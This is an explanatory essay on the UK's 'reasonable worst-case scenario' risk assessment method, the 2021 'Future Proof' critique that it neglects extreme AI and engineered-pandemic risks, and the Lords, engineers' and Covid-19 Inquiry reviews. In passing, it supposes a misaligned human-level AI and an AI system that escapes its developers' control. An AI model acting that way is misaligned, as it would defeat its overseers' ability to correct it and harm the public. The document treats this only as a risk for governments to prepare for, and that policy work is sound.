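# The critique of "reasonable worst-case" risk assessment for extreme AI and pandemic risks

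## How the UK assessed national risks before Covid-19

The UK government keeps a ranked list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, from floods and blackouts to terrorist attacks and pandemics. For each one, officials write a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging yet plausible version of the risk, and score its likelihood and the damage it would do. Critics argue that this procedure leaves out the rarest and largest catastrophes, such as those that advanced AI or an engineered pandemic might cause. "Future Proof", a 2021 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes this argument. Defenders reply that no government can plan for everything, and that a scenario only has to be bad enough to show planners what they need to build. Much of the dispute is about details of the method, and the version in use when Covid-19 arrived dated from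 2019.

### The assessments and who uses them

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of emergency planning, compiled the older of the two official assessments, the National Risk Assessment. This classified document ranked domestic emergencies that might occur over the following five years. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, records in its *Module 1 report* that pandemic influenza was the top risk in the UK's assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19.

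In 2010 the government added a second exercise, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). HM Government's *Fact Sheet 2* described an approach that looked 20 years ahead, included events overseas and sorted the gravest risks into three tiers. The secretariat merged the two assessments in 2019 and kept the name NSRA. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) explained that the secretariat did this so that officials could compare malicious risks with accidents and natural hazards, and domestic risks with foreign ones, in a single framework. The merger also limited the assessment to risks that could plausibly occur within two years and moved the 20-year outlook to an annex of papers on future trends.

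Since 2008 the government has published a less detailed public version of the classified assessment, the National Risk Register (NRR), which groups the scenarios into broad categories, partly because some of them are sensitive. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, the 2019 NSRA contained more than 130 risks. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) had 38 categories, and each category's position on the chart was an average of the risks in it.

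Government departments and local resilience forums use the classified assessment to decide which plans to write and which capabilities to pay for. The forums are partnerships of councils, emergency services and NHS bodies that prepare for emergencies across England and Wales. The devolved governments also relied heavily on the assessment. Hallett found that when the Scottish Government produced its own in 2018, it replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones and did little separate analysis, so officials' choices in London tended to carry through to the rest of the UK. The public register has a wider readership, including businesses and households.

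### The 2019 method, step by step

The first step was to decide which risks to include. Under the official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, a risk had to be either a civil emergency in the legal sense or a serious threat to national security, and there had to be a credible possibility of it occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year or, for attacks, evidence that somebody had the intent and the means and that the UK was vulnerable. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) had used a threshold of 1 in 20,000 over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year.

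Officials wanted a representative list of risks rather than a complete one, so they set a risk aside if its effects resembled those of a more likely risk, if it would not strain central government, or if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". The last reason could apply to any danger without a track record. Such risks went into a holding category for later review.

Next, a lead department wrote one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. It could consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics, and independent expert groups reviewed risks that spanned several departments. The guidance defined the scenario as "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", based on intelligence, data or historical precedent. HM Government's 2020 register defined it as the "worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk" once officials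 had discounted highly unlikely variations. Neither definition specifies how unlikely a variation must be before officials may discount it. Chronic risks such as modern slavery fitted the format badly because they build up over time and have no single event to describe, so departments described them as an increase over a set period.

Departments described each risk with a single worst-case scenario for two reasons. The first was to make the risks comparable. If one department described a mild flood and another a devastating cyber attack, the ranking would be meaningless, so everyone had to pitch their scenario at a similar level of severity. The second was to work out how large an emergency to prepare for. The Cabinet Office illustrated this with invented numbers: if the scenarios include an industrial accident with 200 casualties, a terrorist attack with 400, a flood with 1,000 and a riot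 with 50, planners prepare for 1,000 casualties, whatever the cause. It called such figures planning assumptions, and argued that flexible arrangements of this kind give some protection against risks that nobody foresaw. That seems right as long as the unforeseen event is similar in size and kind to something already on the list.

Another reason was practical. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told Hallett's inquiry that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to work through multiple pandemic scenarios.

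After settling on a scenario, the department estimated how likely it was to occur within the next year. For accidents and natural hazards, it used data, models and expert judgement. For attacks, officials weighed the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and expressed the result as a percentage. Each scenario then went into one of five likelihood bands. The lowest was for anything less likely than 1 in 500 a year, or 0.2%, and the boundaries between the higher bands were 1%, 5% and 25%.

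The percentage was the likelihood of the specific scenario, not of the risk in general. A department that wrote a harsher scenario would normally have to give it a lower likelihood, so its choice of scenario changed the risk's position on both the likelihood and impact axes.

The department then assessed impact using a template that covered seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials scored each from 0 to 5 and combined the results into one overall score. On the scale HM Government published in 2020, the top level begins above 1,000 deaths in the UK or £10 billion in economic cost, although the government described these figures as indications, not strict criteria.

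Finally, officials placed the scenario on the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Scenarios in the red zone were likely to get their own plan. Planners relied on generic preparations for scenarios of limited or moderate impact, and judged severe but less likely ones case by case. The matrix covered only single events. Departments listed other risks that might worsen theirs or share a cause with them, but nobody scored the combinations.

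Both scales are coarse at their extremes. The lowest likelihood band covers a two-hundredfold range, from just under 1 in 500 down to 1 in 100,000, the threshold for inclusion. The top impact level has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people could get the same impact rating as one that killed several hundred thousand.

### Two diseases on the matrix

The Department of Health and Social Care was responsible for two scenarios about outbreaks of human disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. Hallett collected the figures from three successive assessments.

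| Assessment | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | Emerging disease deaths | Emerging disease casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The department modelled the influenza scenario on the pandemic of 1918. Half the population falls ill, and there is one death for every forty casualties. That ratio is the same in 2016 and 2019, so the rise to 820,000 deaths reflects more people falling ill, not a deadlier virus. The scenario got the maximum overall impact score of 5.

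When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, he received a note that put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That falls in the middle of the five likelihood bands. But it is a rate for pandemics of any severity, and the method called for the likelihood of the worst case. The Cabinet Office did note in 2019 that milder pandemics were more likely than its own figure implied.

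For the emerging disease, the department imagined an airborne infection that reaches the UK from abroad. The 2019 text mentions the 2003 SARS outbreak and the 2015 outbreak in South Korea of MERS, another coronavirus disease, but Hallett traced the underlying data to SARS. The department scored the scenario 3 for impact, with low confidence. The Cabinet Office's public register gave an even smaller number in 2017, up to 100 deaths from an emerging disease, compared with 20,000 to 750,000 from pandemic influenza. The 2020 edition raised the figure for the most dangerous new diseases to "hundreds".

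The gap between the two scenarios comes almost entirely from the assumption that a new disease would spread as poorly as SARS did. The emerging disease kills one in ten casualties, which makes it four times as lethal as the influenza, but the influenza affects more than 16,000 times as many people. Although the method was meant to make risks comparable, the department also treated countermeasures differently in the two cases. It assumed that basic contact tracing would control the emerging disease, while its influenza figures took no account of any response.

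There was no separate scenario for a disease other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza, an omission the Covid-19 Inquiry later condemned. The expert advice behind the smaller scenario was more guarded than the scenario itself. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the department, called such an event "likely" but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that.

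The Cabinet Office acknowledged that a new virus could be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so pandemics "significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case" were possible. It gave this possibility two sentences under the heading "Variations" and did not score it. Planners received the influenza scenario's figure of 820,000 excess deaths. The next largest figure under the same planning assumption was 3,000, from cold and snow.

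### Doubts before 2020

An early challenge to the reasonable worst case came from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. It killed at least 18,500 people worldwide, by the government's later count, while the British planning figure was 750,000 deaths in the UK alone. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, her independent review of the UK response, Hine (2010) worried that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. She declined to say what the right number was, but recommended that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser convene a working group on how officials calculated planning scenarios. She also pointed out that ministers would have to decide whether to pay for the full worst case. Officials accepted at least her point about language, since influenza planning guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists among the lessons of 2009 that people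 had not understood the word "reasonable". Hine's concern was almost the opposite of later critics', because in 2010 the scenario looked far too grim for the event.

The Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office also commissioned an expert study, known as a Blackett Review, of "High Impact Low Probability Risks". Its executive summary, included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's documents (2024), proposes building on existing practice, with new thinking in some areas. Officials clearly knew that rare, severe events needed special attention.

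Mark Walport, Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2013 to 2017, wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, in October 2013 to recommend that he approve that year's National Risk Assessment. He added that departments used it "fairly effectively" for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for decisions about preventing them. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials in June and October 2014, and later told Hallett's inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". He had limited leverage because, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023* (2023) records, his job was to ensure that the assessment had relevant scientific advice, and he did not have overall responsibility for the document.

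Workshops that the secretariat held in 2014 recommended a greater focus on prevention. In 2017 the board overseeing the new NSRA decided that this aim was admirable but should not make the document less agile. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, by then chief scientific adviser, told Hammond that the method also did not adequately capture how one risk can set off or amplify others. She agreed that this was worth exploring.

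Outside government, criticism centred on the tiered assessments of 2010 and 2015. The House of Commons Defence Committee objected to the assumption that anyone can reliably predict which threats will materialise, according to Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’*. In *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, Blagden (2018) accepted that weighing severity against likelihood is a useful rule of thumb, but identified nine limitations. He described those he thought most serious in the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), a House of Lords transcript. Politicians do not want events to prove them wrong, he said, so they lengthen the list of risks or broaden its categories; "instability overseas", from the 2015 version, could cover almost anything. He added that risks interact, yet the assessment had put international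 military conflict in the top tier and chemical, biological or nuclear attack in the second, even though the worst outcome of such a conflict would be an attack of that kind.

Blagden also said that a category such as terrorism runs from the murder of one soldier in London to a nuclear version of the September 11 attacks, and that a single label can hide the difference. The Cabinet Office acknowledged a similar problem in the 2019 NSRA, writing that picking one scenario for a group of risks "can mask cumulative risk". It gave the example of animal disease, where an outbreak of foot and mouth might be unlikely but an outbreak of at least one of the many other exotic diseases was much more likely. Blagden was worried about severity and the Cabinet Office about likelihood, but both problems come from using one reasonable worst-case scenario to represent a wide range of events.

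## The 2021 argument that the method leaves out extreme risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) in June 2021, when Covid-19 had already killed more than 100,000 people in the UK and the government was reviewing how it assessed risks. *Future Proof* argued that the pandemic had exposed a general weakness, and that a government which improved only its pandemic plans would be preparing for a repeat of the last crisis. Toby Ord, a philosopher, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the centre. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was one of eight other contributors and supplied the part on risk management.

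They define extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks, which might kill a tenth of humanity or more, and existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. For comparison, a little over 1% of the UK population would die in the official influenza scenario.

Ord and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural effects, such as power concentrating in a few companies and states. They thought that widespread use of AI as it existed in 2021 could already contribute to extreme risks. They also argued that a human-level AI whose aims did not match human values would be an extreme risk in its own right, and cited a survey in which the median scientist expected human-level AI by 2040. They worried more about disease outbreaks from laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks than about natural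 ones, because biotechnology is making dangerous pathogens easier to build.

Their criticism of the NSRA takes up only three bullet points:

- Future risks and low-probability risks "tend to be excluded".
- The way the assessment separates risks and presents uncertainty may confuse decision makers, particularly because its definition of "reasonable worst-case scenario" is unclear.
- It should include a robust assessment of vulnerability, meaning how well existing safeguards and crisis plans would work.

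They also say that the UK identifies risks reasonably well compared with other countries. Their main evidence that the method leaves out extreme risks is an estimate of up to 100 deaths from an emerging disease. They attribute it to the most recent public register, but it comes from the 2017 edition. The 2020 figure was also far too low.

Most of the detailed reasoning is in companion papers. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords committee in February 2021 that the assessment's entry threshold, time horizon and impact scale each work against extreme risks. He called any risk that could kill thousands "extreme", a looser definition than the one in "Future Proof". He drew on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), which he wrote with Caroline Baylon after interviews with current and former civil servants. That paper also criticised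 officials for describing risks according to what seems reasonable to plan for.

### Discarding what is unlikely

Officials discarded unlikely possibilities twice, first through the 1 in 100,000 entry threshold and then by discounting unlikely variations of the risks they kept.

Hilton argued that the threshold is inconsistent with how carefully Britain manages other dangers. He gave the example of the Health and Safety Executive, which asks nuclear power stations to keep the risk of death to any member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. The comparison doesn't quite work, because if a disaster that would kill everyone in the country had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, each person would face exactly that risk. A better objection is the scale of the loss. A disaster at the threshold that killed a million people would mean ten expected deaths a year, five times as many as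 an accident with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 200.

If Ord's estimates are right, though, the threshold does not exclude the risks that "Future Proof" focuses on most. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Spread evenly over the century, these are yearly chances of about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000, well above the threshold. The natural risks in his table, such as asteroids at 1 in a million per century, fall below it. The rule that leaves out risks with too little evidence to assess was more likely than the threshold to exclude AI.

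The discounting of unlikely variations is harder to defend, because nobody has specified what "reasonable" means. In July 2020, Hilton, Ord and Haydn Belfield sent the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute's *Written Evidence* to a House of Commons inquiry. It quotes the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson on how planners chose the influenza scenario. Ferguson told MPs in 2011 that the true worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected, but that this seemed "almost unpreparable for". He said planners used the 1918 pandemic instead because the NHS could reasonably plan for it at a reasonable cost. If so, officials limited the scenario to what the health service could handle, then plotted the result as a measure of the danger. This account is one scientist's recollection of one scenario, and Hilton qualified it with "if this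 is correct".

His other example is weaker. He calculated that the financial crisis in the 2020 register was ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates, which put the cost at about £1.2 trillion. But the register's overall score combines seven kinds of harm, and a banking collapse would score low on several of them, so the score can't simply be converted into pounds.

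### Looking two years ahead

The two-year horizon makes little difference to the score of a constant risk, because officials estimate the likelihood for the next year anyway. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, pointed out that small yearly chances add up. They cited models in which the yearly chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17%. At that rate, a child born today would have a nearly 60% chance of living through one. That is a good argument for investing in protection that lasts for decades, but it doesn't show that the horizon hides the risk, since a 1.17% chance would fall in the middle of the five likelihood bands.

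The two-year horizon matters much more for risks that are growing. If officials had applied it strictly, a danger expected in 2040, the survey date given in "Future Proof", would not have entered the assessment until 2038. The annex on long-term trends did not fill this gap, because nobody scored the trends or placed them on the matrix.

Roger Hargreaves, who had recently become director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the horizon before the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in November 2020. He said that a shorter period allows more specific scenarios, that planners can greatly improve the response to most emergencies within two years, and that other parts of government handle long-term problems such as climate change. Martin Rees, the astronomer and a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, replied that protective clothing lasts ten years in storage, so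 it makes sense to buy it for a pandemic expected once in twenty years. Hargreaves agreed that many organisations should prepare over longer periods.

His defence is reasonable for floods, where planners know what to buy and can buy it quickly. It is less convincing for AI or engineered pathogens, where much of the useful work is research, regulation and international agreement, which can all take more than two years. Climate change also had its own official long-term risk assessment. When a committee member asked how the process handled unprecedented risks such as AI, Hargreaves mentioned trend analysis, horizon scanning and conversations with academics, but no equivalent for AI of the climate assessment.

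Hilton also thought officials did not look back far enough. They added volcanic ash as a risk in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although there were good records of a much larger eruption there in the 1780s.

### An impact scale with no higher levels

The impact scale stops at level 5, and each level starts at roughly five times as many deaths as the one below. Hilton calculated that if the scale continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have reached level 7 or 8 by early 2021. The table extends his calculation to other cases, using deaths alone.

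| Event | UK deaths | Level on the official scale | Level if the scale continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging disease scenario, 2019 | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| Invented event A | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Influenza scenario, 2019 | 820,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Invented event B | 2 million | 5 | 9 |
| Death of the whole population | about 67 million | 5 | 11 |

Suppose each of the two invented events has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Both go into the lowest likelihood band and the top impact level, so they share a cell in the matrix and a minister could not tell them apart. Yet event A would cause an average of 2 deaths a year and event B 2,000. HM Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still describes a pandemic by one impact score and one likelihood band.

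Hilton accepted that the NSRA "does not actively ignore" such risks. Planners still received the full influenza death toll. The cap therefore distorts priorities among the listed risks but does not exclude any risk from the list. Adding more levels would easily fix this.

### One scenario for a whole class

The July 2020 submission to the Commons objected that the assessment treated "emerging infectious disease" as a single risk. It proposed three scenarios instead. The first was a highly infectious disease, influenza or not, that nobody can contain and that kills a small but significant share of patients, as in 1918. The second was a deadlier disease that health services can contain, like SARS or Ebola. The third was a disease both uncontained and highly lethal, based on the Black Death or on an exercise in which experts try to invent the worst plausible outbreak. The submission said there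 was no known government preparation for this third scenario.

How much a single scenario leaves out depends on how heavy the risk's tail is. A standard statistical model, the Pareto distribution, can illustrate this. In it, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible loss and a is a number that sets how quickly large losses become rare. A low value of a means a heavy tail. The worst fraction p of events begins at a loss of m × p^(−1/a). Adding up the expected losses beyond that point and dividing by the total gives their share:

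p^((a−1)/a)

The formula holds when a is greater than 1. If a is 3, the worst 1% of events account for about 5% of all expected loss, so a planner who leaves them out misses little of that loss. If a is 1.2, they account for about 46%, all of which officials would ignore if they discounted those events as "highly unlikely".

Real death tolls cannot exceed the population, so the pure model exaggerates the tail. But with a smallest loss of 1,000 deaths and a ceiling of 67 million, the share for a = 1.2 only falls from 46% to about 41%. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows the right value of a for AI disasters, or whether they follow a Pareto distribution at all. The calculation shows that leaving out the tail can be a large error, and officials could not assume the error is small without some view of the tail's shape.

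More scenarios would help, but each would still describe one hazard at a time. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues argued that catastrophes tend to come from a hazard interacting with weaknesses in society. They recommended asking which critical system would fail, how the damage would spread around the world and why attempts to stop it might not work. This is a sensible way to find missing scenarios, but officials could not place the results directly on a matrix.

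### When a risk counts only as a consequence

Officials can also leave out a danger by classifying it as an effect of other dangers. Hilton and Shah (2021), in *Why are food shortages not listed as a risk in the National Risk Register?*, found that the 2018 NSRA listed "disruption to food supplies" as a shared consequence of many risks rather than a risk in its own right, and that the public register did not mention it.

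They cited research for the Foreign Office that estimated a chance of about 1 in 200 a year, and rising, that harvests would fail in several major growing regions at once, with the loss of 10% of the world's food. That probability is far above the entry threshold. A global shortfall of less than 1% had caused the price spike of 2007–08. They also thought many useful preparations would cost only £1 million to £10 million each.

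One argument for the official classification is that if ten different emergencies could interrupt food supplies, one plan for the interruption is more useful than ten plans for the causes. The government's planning assumptions work this way. But the approach only covers shortages up to the size of those in the listed scenarios, and a worldwide harvest failure might cause a much larger one. Hilton and Shah also could not tell whether any department was responsible for shared consequences. They offered other possible explanations for the omission, including a judgement that the risk was too unlikely, and concluded that the NSRA still identified "the vast majority of the risks to the UK".

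### The case for the method

Officials mainly answer that a reasonable worst-case scenario is a planning tool. In a written answer of September 2019, reproduced in Streetguide's *Emergencies* (2019), the government explained that the scenarios show which capabilities the country needs and are not meant as predictions. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that the process was "not a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie". He said that a large meteor strike was right on the borderline, but officials left it out because they could not meaningfully assess or plan for it.

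This is a good answer to the complaint that the scenarios are not the worst imaginable. Hospital planners need to know how many beds to provide, and a scenario in which everyone dies doesn't help with that. But Hargreaves also said that the assessment gives ministers an objective basis for comparing risks and that departments cite it when they ask the Treasury for money. Both uses require the scenarios to reflect the relative size of the risks. If officials wrote one scenario to match what the NHS could cope with and another to match the last outbreak, ministers would learn little about which danger is greater by comparing them.

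Defenders can add that preparing for one emergency often helps in another. In their July 2020 submission, the critics accept that some of the work on influenza proved useful against Covid-19, but they also list what did not carry over. The influenza plans did not discuss lockdowns, and they assumed that a vaccine would arrive within four to six months. Hargreaves said that experts had agreed on influenza as the pandemic to plan for, and that there was no "significant vocal minority" warning about coronaviruses. Hilton cited a warning in a 2016 World Economic Forum report that a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions, so the possibility had been published, even if few people were raising it with the government. The argument is weaker still for AI. Emergency services and backup power would help after an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, but they would not stop an AI system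 that its developers could no longer control.

The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that any likelihood given for an unprecedented AI catastrophe is a guess. Ord calls his own figures rough estimates. If a catastrophe killed everyone in the UK, his estimate of a 1 in 10 chance per century would mean about 67,000 expected deaths a year, a figure based on one philosopher's judgement. Putting it on the same chart as flood statistics would make it look far more reliable than it is.

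But leaving a risk out also depends on a guess. Somebody who thought Ord had overestimated the danger from AI by a factor of 100 would put it at about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is the threshold for inclusion. Nobody can estimate this risk precisely enough to establish whether it meets that threshold. Hilton made the same point about uncertain risks in general. The government suggested in its 2021 call for evidence on resilience that it might not be practicable to plan for "statistically unlikely" existential risks. Maas and colleagues replied that many of them are not so unlikely, and that NASA and the European Space Agency plan for asteroids despite the low probability of an impact.

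Hilton proposes relying less on likelihood and asking how bad an event would be and how poorly prepared the country is for it. This avoids guessing the probability, although someone still has to decide which events are plausible enough to examine. Officials did consider vulnerability when they estimated the likelihood of attacks, so the charge that the NSRA ignored it is slightly too strong. They had no equivalent step for accidents and natural hazards. Hilton and Baylon suggested writing two worst cases for each risk, one without countermeasures and one with existing countermeasures. That would have shown that countermeasures were handled inconsistently in the two disease scenarios of 2019.

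### Three lines of defence

The remedy in "Future Proof" is mostly about who is responsible for extreme risks. It uses the "three lines of defence" structure from finance, in which one group manages risks, another oversees that work, and an independent group audits it.

Ord's working paper proposes eight units of two to six civil servants to manage extreme risks inside government departments. One, in the business department, would deal with AI, and another, in the health department, would deal with biological threats. A Chief Risk Officer with a supporting office would assign each risk to a minister, check the resulting plans and run regular vulnerability assessments. A National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff would review the government's work from outside. Ord and colleagues wanted the institute to answer to Parliament and to have an endowment, so that ministers could not cut its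 budget. Its experts would have security clearance to read classified material.

The new structure would cost about £8.3 million a year. Roughly half would pay for the three lines, and the rest would fund the Chief Risk Officer's first changes. Ord and colleagues compare spending of this kind with the cost of Covid-19, which they put at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. By that estimate, a century of the new structure would pay for itself if it reduced the cost of one such pandemic by about 0.3%. The £8.3 million excludes most of the measures the new bodies would recommend, such as stockpiles or a stronger electricity grid, which could cost far more.

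Hargreaves told the Lords committee that his secretariat did not formally audit departments' plans, a gap the Chief Risk Officer could have filled. Ord and colleagues admitted that the structure might become isolated from the rest of government, and proposed an oversight committee to connect its parts. They also described a cheaper option, in which the National Audit Office would do the auditing, though without the institute's specialist knowledge. A witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had not created the Chief Risk Officer post.

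New bodies would not by themselves lengthen the two-year horizon or add levels to the top of the impact scale, and the government could have made either change without them. Ord and Mercer asked for a longer horizon directly in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a later paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, written with the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

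## What official reviews found between 2021 and 2025

In January 2021, before "Future Proof" came out, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for an outside review of the NSRA, the first that the assessment had received. A House of Lords committee was by then taking evidence on the same subject, and Hallett's public inquiry into Covid-19 followed. All three criticised the government's risk assessment method, although none was mainly about the global catastrophes that worried Ord and colleagues.

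### The engineers' review

The Royal Academy of Engineering submitted its review in September 2021 and published an account of it in 2023. The team consulted more than 130 stakeholders in government departments, local resilience forums and other public bodies about how they used the NSRA. It also compiled 17 case studies of how other organisations handle risk, including Shell's long-range energy scenarios and the Met Office's weather warnings, and tested its draft recommendations in workshops. Much of the evidence came from people who used the NSRA, so the review is a better guide to whether planners found it helpful than to whether it missed risks nobody was planning for.

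The Academy's team identified an assumption that officials may never have stated: that a country prepared for the reasonable worst case would also cope with milder, more probable versions of the same risk. The Academy advised risk planners to question this, because different versions of a risk can need different responses, not just a larger or smaller version of the same one. It recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, including the worst case and several other plausible versions. It acknowledged that good scenarios require a lot of data and expert time, and that readers may assume the listed scenarios are the only ones likely to happen.

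The Academy wanted likelihood to stop being the main basis for setting priorities. Historical records make it fairly easy to estimate how often a river floods, but they are little help with a terrorist attack or an event that has never happened. The Academy also noted that a detailed scenario may have almost no chance of occurring in exactly that form. This is a problem for the 2019 method, in which officials attached a percentage to one specific scenario, because each added detail lowers that percentage without reducing the danger the scenario represents.

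The Academy recommended a separate but linked process for chronic risks, which fitted the scenario format badly and could confuse local planners. It also wanted the government to review each risk as often as that risk changes. Flood risk changes more slowly than the two-year cycle, and cyber risk changes much faster. AI risk is surely closer to cyber risk.

### Impact against preparedness

The last of the Academy's 13 recommendations was more radical. It proposed that the government try out a matrix with impact on one axis and preparedness, instead of likelihood, on the other. Officials would draw it up like this:

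1. They gather data, decide whom to consult and map how risks and response plans depend on one another.
2. They write a range of scenarios for each risk. For flooding, these might vary the depth of the water, how long it stays, whether it hits a town or the countryside, and whether the power fails too.
3. They work out how much damage each scenario would do if nobody mitigated it. They record the range and the maximum, and separate the consequences that many emergencies share, such as deaths and power cuts, from those specific to this risk.
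4. They judge how well the country would cope. Departments assess the shared consequences together, and the department in charge of the risk assesses the rest.
5. They plot each risk by its impact and by how prepared the country is. High-impact risks with low preparedness need the most work, and a risk should move across the chart as preparations improve.

This chart can include risks to which nobody can attach a probability, and ministers can use it to see whether their spending has made a difference. Hilton had asked the Lords committee for something very similar in February 2021. The Academy tested the idea on flooding, with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency. Flooding was about the easiest case it could have chosen, because floods are common and well measured.

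The Royal Academy of Engineering accepted that likelihood is useful for natural hazards and still matters for risks where the country cannot quickly scale up its response, presumably because somebody has to pay for such a response in advance. If a vaccine factory takes years to build, ministers need some idea of how likely a pandemic is before deciding whether to build it. The Academy suggested showing likelihood on the matrix or considering it separately, but did not investigate either option. This is a significant gap for the risks in "Future Proof", because much of the useful preparation for them is slow.

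### The Lords committee

The House of Lords committee that had questioned Hargreaves published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. Its members had heard from 85 witnesses and read a sensitive version of the NSRA, which they used to check their conclusions. They knew the critics' case well, since Hilton and Avin had both sent them evidence and Rees was a member.

The committee described a reasonable worst case as a "subjective judgement" between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, which gives officials wide discretion. It concluded that the NSRA was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it. It found "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and warned that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence about which risks to put first. It also thought the two-year horizon did not properly account for slow-moving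 or unlikely risks. Vallance, whose job included reviewing the finished assessment, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

This is official support for much of Hilton's argument. But the committee defined extreme risks as events, regional or global, that would damage many aspects of society. Its finding of bias therefore covers far more than the catastrophes in "Future Proof".

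The committee took evidence on specific risks, including AI, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. Some witnesses said a two-year horizon was too short for long-term dangers, and others said it did not allow for how fast technological risks change. Both complaints could apply to AI, whose capabilities change within months and whose most serious dangers may take longer to appear.

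The House of Lords committee recommended what it called generalised resilience, with the government putting less effort into forecasting particular emergencies and more into coping with disruption of any kind. Ord proposed almost the reverse, with separate units for AI and biological threats. But the two agreed on oversight. The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, and wanted annual audits and planners accountable to Parliament.

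Honest audits of preparedness would have been useful in 2019. The committee noted that the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how ready they are for disease outbreaks, ranked the UK second in the world that year. The Academy suggested this index as a model for scoring preparedness. If officials had used the index to draw the Academy's matrix in 2019, they would have put a pandemic among the severe risks for which the UK was well prepared.

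### The Covid-19 Inquiry

Hallett published her first report in July 2024, after hearing from 68 witnesses. She identified five flaws in how the UK had assessed risk before the pandemic:

- Officials relied too much on one pandemic scenario, influenza, and on how likely it was.
- They planned to deal with illness and death, not to stop the disease from spreading.
- They did not adequately consider how one emergency can cause others, including through the government's own response.
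- They overlooked long-term problems such as poor health and poverty, which made many people more vulnerable.
- They did not connect the assessment to the skills, technology and systems that a response would need, such as large-scale testing.

In April 2022, an official board on pandemic preparedness pointed out that the risk assessment still did not fully cover the effects of measures such as lockdowns, even though lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

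Hallett found that, because SARS and MERS were recent, a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable and "not a black swan event". Several witnesses and departments had told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Jimmy Whitworth, one of the inquiry's expert witnesses on infectious disease, said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Hallett described the lack of a scenario for one as a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

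Hallett also doubted that the country was ready even for the smaller disease scenario. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When she asked for it, the government disclosed no such plan, and she was not satisfied that one had ever existed. She received only two interim plans from public health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014. For more than a decade, nobody who approved the assessment seems to have checked that the national plan existed, which is a good argument for the independent audits that Ord and the Lords committee wanted.

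Hallett's third recommendation is that the UK and devolved governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. They should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider prevention as well as response, and analyse how emergencies combine. They should also include long-term risks and vulnerable people, and take account of what the country can do. The reasonable worst case would remain, but Hallett wanted scenarios "up to and beyond" it, and those beyond it matter most to the critics.

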